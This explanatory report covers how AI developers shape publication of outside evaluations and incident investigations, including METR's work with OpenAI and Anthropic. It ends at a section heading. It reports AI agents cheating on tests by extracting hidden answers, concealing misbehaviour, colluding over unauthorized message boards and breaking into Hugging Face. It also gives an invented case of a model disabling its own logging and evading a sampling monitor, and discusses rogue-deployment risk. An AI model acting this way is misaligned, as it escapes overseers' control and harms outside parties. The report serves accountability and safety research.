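# Who controls publication when AI developers give outside researchers special access

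## What do developers ask of researchers in return for special access?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the large AI models behind products like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Outside researchers study these models to learn what they can do and how they fail. Much of this research needs no permission, but the rest depends on the developer, which may have to share an unreleased model or records that the public never sees. Privileged access is access to models, data, staff or premises that a developer grants to chosen outsiders and not to the public. An assessor is an outside person or organisation that studies a developer's systems under such access. Developers usually grant it by contract, and the contract can determine what the assessor may publish as well as see.

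### What the public product leaves out

Anyone with an account can question a model and count the answers. Some developers also release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained program, so researchers can run it on rented computers without asking anyone. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents, lists 15 evaluation reports in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Twelve were done in partnership with developers, and the other three, all on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, had no company involvement.

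A model is hard to study through the product built on it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written with Google's support, distinguishes the model, which is the trained network, from the system a company builds around it, which includes an interface and safety filters. When a chatbot declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the model was unable to answer or a filter blocked the answer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that usage caps can leave researchers with too few results for sound statistics, and that tests of a released model come too late to inform the decision to release it.

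Assessors ask for early access to models and for versions without safeguards. METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before deployment and published a summary in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave a panel of specialists a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request however harmful, and had them try biological scenarios of their own. The specialists scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Such versions need careful handling. OpenAI (2026) reported that models had acted outside the intended boundaries at two testing partners during recent hacking tests, some of which use lowered safeguards.

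Developers can also withhold raw reasoning text, the working that many models write out before they answer. OpenAI let several organisations read this text during tests of GPT-5. Among other things, they were looking for sandbagging, where a model that detects a test does worse on purpose, which may not be evident from the answer alone.

Internal incidents are even harder to study from outside. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, METR said a thorough investigation would require running all the models involved, seeing complete transcripts or reconstructing the incident, and interviewing staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Staff can explain what a log entry means or why a team chose one setting over another, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in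 *Frontier AI Auditing*, knew of only one staff interview in the deeper arrangements they surveyed. Some assessors have since had deeper access, spending weeks in 2026 testing the monitoring systems that Anthropic and OpenAI run on their own agents.

Most special access still doesn't include the model's internals. With black-box access, researchers send questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and white-box access lets researchers inspect the whole network. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that grey-box and white-box access were "highly limited".

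### Assessors and sponsors

METR and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, are non-profits. Irregular, which tests hacking skills, and Gray Swan, which attacks safeguards, are companies that sell their services. University researchers also take part. In December 2025 a Princeton group joined METR, the research organisation RAND and others to found the AI Evaluator Forum, which works on shared standards. Among government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has fewer resources and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with seven other countries and the European Union, according to the network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

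Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people assess the most advanced models full time. These assessors study fewer than a dozen or so developers, so an assessor that falls out with one of them loses a large share of what there is to study.

A sponsor is whoever supplies the money, data or access that a study depends on, so a developer can be a sponsor without paying anyone. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes how Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deceptive behavior, handles payment. Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price. It turns down work where the pay depends on the outcome, refuses other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff off evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation,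 in cash or in credits for using its models, and says that no payment depends on results.

METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the small units of text by which developers meter the use of a model, so free tokens amount to free computing.

Assessors can replace a developer's money more easily than its special access. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and an assessor with enough donors could buy its tokens at list price. But only Anthropic can provide access to an unreleased Claude model. An assessor that declines payment therefore removes one source of the developer's influence, though probably the weaker one.

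### An access agreement, step by step

Developers first choose which assessors get access. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, wrote in August 2025 that developers engage assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The developer judges what meets that standard, and it can pick an assessor whose methods it knows, one with a narrow specialty, or none. An organisation it passes over usually cannot appeal.

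Next the parties settle the scope: which version of the model, which questions, what kind of access and for how long. The forum advises giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, which is sensible security but lets the developer decide what is necessary. A time limit is perhaps the least conspicuous form of control, since evaluators may run out of time before they find anything the developer would want to suppress. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods or repeat failed tests.

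Before receiving confidential information, the assessor signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids passing it on. The developer can limit what the assessor publishes through the agreement's definition of "confidential". A narrow definition might cover only the model's design, while a broad one can cover everything the model writes, which makes the assessor's own results confidential as soon as they are produced. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR's early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude were "all under NDA" and gave it no right to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies.

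Confidentiality covers much more than the eventual report. Under METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff give each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and use it even with colleagues who know which model it is. Only the researchers on an evaluation may see what the model writes. METR also asks staff to avoid remarks like "No lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task" outside official communication, and warns that even confirming that they lack access to something can give information away. These precautions are METR's own, and they mean that people who know a good deal about unreleased models have to be guarded when they talk about AI in public.

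The model normally stays on the developer's servers during the work, so the developer can slow the assessor down with tight usage limits, or spoil earlier results by updating the model partway through. Brundage and colleagues list both as practical obstacles for evaluators, though neither is necessarily deliberate. Unless the contract says otherwise, the developer may also be able to watch the tests as they run. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it is hard to fully trust that evaluators are independent if they have no privacy of their own. Some developers promise not to keep the data, but companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on an assessor's test questions. Training on the questions would make them useless for later tests.

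When researchers draft their findings, they depend on facts that only the developer has. METR wanted to know whether its findings on an OpenAI model fitted the company's internal results, and OpenAI attested that the two did not contradict each other. Charnock and colleagues class such assurances as the minimal level of disclosure. The assessor can publish the assurance or leave it out, but cannot check it without the underlying results.

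The developer may then read the draft. Pre-publication review is a sponsor's right to read a text before it is published. Contracts differ greatly in what the sponsor may do after reading it.

When outside findings are published, the developer's account is often the first or the most prominent. Results commonly reach the public through a system card, the document that a developer issues about a new model. The developer chooses how much space an outside finding gets in the card and what appears next to it. An assessor can correct a thin summary only if it has the right to publish a separate report.

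Finally, a developer can revoke access, either by withdrawing it during a study or by not renewing it. Brundage and colleagues write that because access to the next model depends on good relations, assessors may feel an implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that would put it at risk. Several of these authors work for assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have firsthand knowledge of this position. They describe the incentive but do not measure how often it changes a report. That would be difficult to measure because the pressure can exist without the developer saying or doing anything.

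### What a developer may do to a sentence

Suppose that an assessor has tested an unreleased model and writes this (invented) sentence in its draft:

> The model turned off logging of its own actions in 9 of 40 trials. The company's monitor, which checks one action in fifty, missed all nine.

A comment right lets the developer suggest changes, but the researcher decides whether to make them. For example, the developer might object that the trials were artificial and propose adding "In a contrived setting" to the start of the sentence reporting them. If the researcher thinks the setting was realistic, they can publish the sentence unchanged.

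A redaction right lets the developer remove specified kinds of information, usually non-public facts. The developer could remove "which reads one action in fifty", a detail that would help someone evade the monitor. Readers would still learn that the monitor failed nine times out of nine, but not the most likely reason. If the NDA counts the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, as excerpts that OpenAI has published do, a right to remove confidential information could cover the whole sentence.

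An approval right, also called a veto, means that the assessor can publish nothing until the developer agrees. The developer could withhold consent until the sentence read "The model sometimes behaved unexpectedly, and the company is improving its monitoring." It could also refuse the whole report, or not reply until the model had been on sale for months. Even if the developer never does any of this, the assessor has signed away the power to print the original sentence over its objection.

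Other terms apply to the report as a whole. A naming restriction forbids saying which model was tested or which company took part. A silent exit lets a participant leave an assessment without the public being told that it took part. A disclosure period delays publication for a fixed time so that the developer can fix what the assessor found, but unlike a veto, it cannot block publication indefinitely.

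### Three meanings of "independent"

Developers and assessors both call this work independent, but the word can mean different things. Often it means that the developer does not pay for the work. METR is independent in this sense, but Apollo Research is not when it charges a developer for an evaluation.

Developers may also choose the question that outside assessors study. When OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss, a model with public weights, it had already run its own worst-case tests, and it asked outsiders to review its methods instead of repeating the tests. Their advice led to changes in the final procedure. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this kind of check from open-ended assessments, in which outsiders select their own methods.

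It can also mean control of the text, the power to decide what is published, how it is worded and when it appears. This does not follow from the other two. An assessor that refuses all payment and designs every test may still need the developer's approval to publish anything, while a paid tester whose contract gives the developer only a right to comment can publish a damning result the same week.

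## What control have AI developers had over outside evaluations of their models?

When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it wrote in a "note on independence" that it had worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the post. Even so, METR could publish, which the terms of its 2023 pilots had not allowed. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, wrote in an online comment that the redactions were details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on August 1. Sato wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone.

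In the checklist, METR asks a developer to confirm statements that METR cannot test for itself, for example that training did not teach the model to hide its reasoning. METR then relies on the answers when it judges the risk. In its November 2025 report on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR included summaries of the answers and said that it had not verified them.

METR could not publish even a summary of OpenAI's answer on one assumption, which concerned how far the company's models might improve over six months. METR estimated this using the models' "time horizon", the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. It settled on an upper bound of 20 hours, which it considered too low for the catastrophes it was studying. On the assumptions behind that bound, METR wrote only that OpenAI had shared confidential information and that this information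 made METR more confident. OpenAI has an obvious interest in keeping its plans from rivals, but the bound was a main step in the argument that risk was low, and readers had to take part of it on trust.

### What OpenAI's contracts allow

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with assessors on the same day as METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report. One clause lets an assessor use its work in non-commercial research and publications on two main conditions: the assessor discloses no confidential information, and OpenAI approves the text in writing beforehand. OpenAI calls this check a "confidentiality and accuracy review", but the clause sets no limit on the grounds for refusing approval.

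Even an accuracy check gives a developer some say over findings. For example, an assessor might write that a model deceived its user, while the company thinks the model was merely confused. The company could raise this as a factual error, even though it is disputing the finding itself.

The contract defines a non-public model as any version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the time the assessor proposes to publish. Many results therefore stop being confidential on launch day, but results from a version without safeguards may stay confidential indefinitely, because the public never gets that version. Another excerpt gives researchers more freedom. It ends the duty of confidence after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts results that academics obtain from the publicly released version. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ.

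One excerpt also makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an assessor bound by it would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers that OpenAI had to approve the report. OpenAI has not kept the arrangement secret, since it published the excerpts and let METR print its notes on independence. But another assessor's report may have been subject to an approval right even if it doesn't mention one.

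### A veto that OpenAI has not used

METR explained its position most fully in a footnote to its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It had "an informal understanding" with OpenAI that OpenAI would review the report for confidential material and would not judge conclusions about safety or risk. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. It added that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that nobody should therefore mistake the evaluation for robust formal oversight. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report carried almost the same footnote.

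The rest of the GPT-5.6 Sol report suggests that OpenAI kept to the understanding, because it includes findings that a company using its review to suppress embarrassing results would probably have removed. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The cheating also made the measurement of the model's time horizon unreliable, since the result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR also reported that the model concealed misbehavior, and based this partly on incidents that OpenAI had told it about.

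OpenAI's legal right to block publication of non-public information still matters because of how METR reached its reassuring conclusion. With its own measurement in doubt, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores had been confidential and had pointed to a dangerous jump in ability, METR's warning would have rested on non-public information, and OpenAI could lawfully have blocked it. Only the informal understanding would have discouraged OpenAI from doing so, at the time when OpenAI had most to lose by honoring it. That understanding also depends on the people who reached it, and a new legal team could drop it without breaching any contract.

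In its reports on all three OpenAI models, METR found the dangers it studied unlikely or below the relevant threshold. OpenAI has let METR publish embarrassing details, but METR has not yet brought it a finding that a model is too dangerous to release. METR defends the arrangement. It considers it reasonable for developers to check for leaks of their intellectual property, and it wanted to try out how outside evaluation works in practice before adding the friction of formal oversight.

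### When the assessor reviews the redactions

Anthropic tried a different arrangement in 2025. It wrote its own report on sabotage risk, the risk that its models will act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and gave METR both the full text and the version it planned to publish. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers both the report's argument and its redactions. Anthropic asked METR to say how extensive the redactions were, whether the stated reasons for them held up, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

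METR thought the redactions were justified on balance. They covered matters such as how Anthropic trains its models and filters their training data. METR also asked Anthropic to summarize the redacted evidence on how its models differed in capability, and the company added some description to the public version.

The access also let METR test some of Anthropic's assurances. Anthropic had first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR sought to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had completed only one interview by the time it published.

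Only a reviewer with the full text can tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, examined five redactions. Anthropic said four of them protected intellectual property, but METR noted that one of those four contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. METR thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one redacted passage with little downside. It wrote that the redacted material had little influence on its conclusions overall.

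In an appendix, however, METR disclosed that Anthropic also had a general right to veto the review, even though the review assessed Anthropic's own redactions. Two other terms limited the harm a veto could do. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything from the review, and it could say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so people would have known a review was missing if Anthropic had vetoed it. In the end, METR rephrased one minor criticism to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's.

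Anthropic had the same veto in May 2026, when METR delivered a much harsher verdict. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk of AI taking over research and development was very low. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most reassuring answer to the key question was that Opus 4.6 had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, which is compatible with a 49% chance. Anthropic had also written that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question.

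Anthropic let METR publish this review without redactions. That is good evidence that the company tolerated criticism of its reasoning, though METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low.

Developers can also influence a review without redacting anything. They read a draft of the review and fix some of the problems it raises, and the reviewer then drops those criticisms. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published one listed 3 significant and 9 minor. Much of this is what peer review is for, but someone who reads only the final review will think better of the company's first draft than it deserved. In May METR addressed this by publishing two versions. The updated version leaves out the miscounted survey answer, which Anthropic was expected to correct. The original keeps it, and METR recommended that people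 read that version.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In February and March 2026, METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and a wide range of private information. METR wrote a confidential report for each company and could disclose only the non-public facts that the company approved. It then wrote a public report, which ran to more than 300 pages according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

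The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. Each company cleared facts but not conclusions, so METR could interpret those facts as it liked. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones. Under the terms of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, a company could have blocked such a conclusion if it rested on non-public information.

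The companies still had considerable control over the evidence. They could redact any non-public information about themselves, or have METR present it without naming them. METR published a redaction statement, in which an assessor tells readers whether the removed information mattered to the conclusions. METR said that the report noted every redaction of important information. But METR decided what was important, and it acknowledged that this judgment was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any notice in the text.

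Each company could also withdraw for any reason, without public disclosure, until it first approved including any of its non-public information in the report. All four stayed, but if a fifth had joined and then withdrawn, METR could not have disclosed it.

One week before it planned to publish, METR sent the companies a courtesy draft. It told them this was a notice, not a request for approval, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. In effect, the companies had a right to comment. A week gives a company time to correct a mistake and prepare its public response, but not to stall the report.

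METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected its judgment calls. Although no contract required it to, METR said it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. It also said it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

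Leaving out weak and marginal claims is normal editing, and an author with no ties to the companies might have made the same cuts. But an author can hold unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones without noticing. The missing comparisons are a clearer loss, because METR had just examined four rivals over the same month with similar access and was unusually well placed to say which of them took better precautions. METR's own confidentiality policy, published in February 2026, allows some comparisons, since it lets staff say that one company's model outperformed another's on specific tasks.

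### The second exercise

The next exercise examined a single company in more depth. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. However, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

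Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR mentions no general veto in its account of the terms, which is consistent with the aim it had stated in the spring of limiting Anthropic's review to redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, including that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

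Although the terms had improved since May, Anthropic withheld far more from the public. It had redacted nothing from the review of its February report, when it held a veto, but it removed most of the best evidence once it had only a right to redact. METR now saw much more, including material that competitors would pay for, which helps explain the difference. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists details of computing power and training as examples of what the company cannot share. Deeper access gives an assessor better evidence, but the developer may not let it publish much of that evidence.

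METR could tell readers how much evidence had been redacted, but could not show it to them. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. Other experts, who could not see the evidence, might well have interpreted it differently.

METR did publish some unwelcome findings. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released on the same day, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August, the company wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private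 version, it put its central estimate just under two and added that the overall figure might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic could presumably have redacted the private wording as non-public information, but METR was able to use it to show that the public account was more confident than the private one.

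### Individual testers and academics

Individuals usually have less bargaining power than METR. When OpenAI recruited experts for its red-teaming network in 2023 (red-teamers attack a system to find its weak points), it told applicants that membership would not stop them from publishing research. It also warned that projects often came with NDAs or stayed confidential indefinitely. According to Google's technical reports on its Gemini models, outside groups chose their own test methods and Google summarized their findings.

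The academic programmes of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mainly give researchers free credits for models that anyone can pay to use. A researcher on such a programme learns few secrets, so the company has little to redact. The company exerts influence mostly by deciding who gets credits and whether to renew them.

Early testers of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, protested their terms in November 2024. A group of artists posted a tool on Hugging Face that let anyone make videos with the unreleased model. In an open letter, they objected to unpaid testing and to a rule that OpenAI had to approve every output before they shared it. OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary, and it suspended early access within hours. The artists were not conducting a study, but a rule like this would prevent a researcher from showing the public a failed or offensive video without the company's consent.

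The table shows what each arrangement let the developer do. "Not stated" means the published accounts of the terms don't settle the point.

| Agreement | Comment | Redact | Approve | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilots with GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | METR had no right to disclose findings outside the companies | Not stated |
| Sora early testers, 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, for every output | Not stated |
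| METR's reports on GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, 2025–26 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an informal understanding that review covered confidentiality only | Not stated |
| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, October 2025 | Yes | Yes | Review under an NDA, with a similar informal understanding | Not stated |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, March and May 2026 | Yes | Yes, and METR could say so | Yes, a general veto | Not silently: METR could say that a review was under way |
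| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Yes, on a draft one week ahead | Yes, or anonymize | Only over the company's own non-public facts | Yes, silently, until it approved the first fact |
| METR's second exercise, August to October 2026 | Not stated | Yes, and METR could say so and say whether it mattered | No veto mentioned | Not stated |

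## How independent were outside investigations of AI incidents?

Most evaluations test what a model might do. Investigators of an incident instead need to find out what went wrong, and the developer, which may be at fault, holds nearly all the evidence. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill worked together to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI announced that it would work with METR on an outside assessment of the models' behavior, and the two organizations agreed on terms on July 29.

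Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on August 26, 2026. Wijk and Cotra work at METR. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and took part under a contract with METR.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They analyzed about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. OpenAI also raised the usage limits tenfold over the three visits and switched off the safety filters that had at first interfered with the analysis.

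The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask the company for data. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. That search would have missed any agent that took part without leaving those signs. After the investigators noted in a draft that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them repeats, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board.

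They then tested how complete the new set of transcripts was by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the week of the attack. OpenAI had also supplied the messages, so the check could not rule out gaps in both sets, but it would have exposed a careless or selective choice of transcripts.

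The investigators could not run the main model involved, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it also prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would do the same thing again, or something worse.

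Wijk and colleagues relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they used the model to search and summarize them, although it also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that its summaries often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review, and worried that they were too charitable. They could not rule out that some were deliberately false. They spot-checked what they could, but they could not have covered this much material in six days without AI help. OpenAI would presumably have objected if they had sent its confidential transcripts to a rival's model.

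### What OpenAI agreed to have investigated

On July 28, the day before the agreement, METR had published a proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder, METR wanted developers to keep systematic records of incidents and to have independent researchers lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least review them in depth. Investigators would establish what the agents had done, then look for the cause in the model's training, which would require searching the training data for similar behavior. METR also suggested removing parts of the data and observing how the model's behavior changed. It acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could give the public some basic facts sooner.

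OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation. The table compares it with the proposal.

| METR's proposal | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Establish which models took part and how their reasoning developed | In scope |
| Establish whether agents colluded or hid what they did | In scope |
| Find out whether they would do worse in other circumstances | Out of scope |
| Trace the behavior to its causes in training | Out of scope |
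| Judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work | Out of scope |
| Run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| See complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of them missing a small amount of activity |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Take weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The parties agreed on seven questions. Six were very similar to questions in METR's proposal, including what instructions the agents had received and in what order they had acted. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehavior.

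The agreement allowed the investigators to examine only the test, which was a reasonable subject and yielded a useful finding. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, and the investigators found that agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. But a developer would probably rather hear that a flawed test provoked its agents than that its own training did. The investigators could not follow up when one OpenAI researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took requests from one another.

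OpenAI also chose the dates, June 26 to July 13. It said a model first gained administrator access to an internal software system on the start date, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the end date. Hugging Face's account supports the end date, but the investigators had no authority to check the start date.

In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI had described relevant events outside that period. It said that agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators did not examine the later break-ins, so they could not confirm OpenAI's account of them.

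Several other exclusions concerned the company's own conduct. The investigators did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, how well OpenAI had investigated it, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. Some of that work might suit a computer security firm better than researchers who specialize in model behavior. But the seven agreed questions were all about the agents and their test, and did not include whether OpenAI had been careless.

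### Who decided what the report said

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could publish a general description of the scope and terms, but it could redact any other non-public information. Almost all the evidence after an incident is non-public, so OpenAI could redact most of what the investigators had learned.

The investigators' private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. A judgment about whether an agent knew it was doing something wrong may depend on a few words of its reasoning, and for the paraphrased passages readers have only the investigators' interpretation. OpenAI also removed some numbers and some context about how the main model was trained and used.

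OpenAI and the investigators worked out wording to tell readers about redactions. A statement on the first page says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. The investigators could not honestly have published that statement if OpenAI had insisted on removing an important fact and refused to let the text mention the gap, so OpenAI had some reason to compromise.

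OpenAI also commented on matters unrelated to confidentiality. The investigators described these comments as feedback, so they were apparently free to reject them. The comments led them to make corrections and edit the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. OpenAI's review had more effect on the text than in June, when METR said the company's review of its GPT-5.6 Sol report had not changed the tone.

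In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their work might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. This concern affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive claims. Such judgment calls can soften a report without making any sentence in it false. METR had dealt with a similar problem in May by publishing two versions of its review of Anthropic's risk report. A list of the main changes made at OpenAI's request would have helped readers here, even if the original had to stay confidential.

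OpenAI wrote its own report on the incident, based partly on the investigation. It did not show the report to the investigators before publishing it, and checking the report's claims was outside the scope of their investigation.

### Does "independent" describe it?

Critics of the arrangement blame OpenAI, not the investigators. They argue that OpenAI demanded very restrictive terms and then took credit for an independent investigation. They would prefer a neutral investigator with editorial independence and the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. If companies refuse, these critics want the law to require such investigations when an incident is serious enough.

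OpenAI extended the access twice, both times after the investigators had raised problems with the data. Wijk and colleagues praised its staff as forthcoming and called the exercise an excellent precedent. They also disclosed the limits of their work at length, and Greenblatt (2026) listed the main exclusions in a short summary, also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

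The investigators' findings also differed from OpenAI's first account. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The agreement did not keep METR from discussing the case elsewhere. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate about the incident and similar risks across the industry.

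These are good reasons to trust what the investigators wrote about the agents, but they don't answer the critics' main complaint about who held the power. OpenAI offered both extensions. If the company had kept to the two planned days, the investigators would have had to rely on transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and they could have done little except say so. The public got an outside account of the agents' behavior but still had to rely largely on OpenAI to learn about the company's own part in the incident.

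### Staff who talk to assessors

An assessor can request only the records it knows about, and it often learns about them from staff. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May, well before the agreed period began. Another researcher helped them examine about 18.8 million entries that were not in the data they worked with directly. Employees can also warn an assessor that a dataset is incomplete or that an official answer is out of date, but they are less likely to do so if they think they could lose their jobs for it.

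On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

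The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

An outsider can't judge between these accounts without knowing what the researchers told METR and what OpenAI's rules allowed them to tell it. A company can reasonably discipline an employee who gives away secrets that no agreement covers, even to a trusted assessor. But whichever account is right, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. Employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with METR, and who aren't sure which rule was broken, have good reason to say less in the next interview. METR can't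 tell readers about these omissions, as it can about a developer's redactions, because it wouldn't know what employees had left out.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

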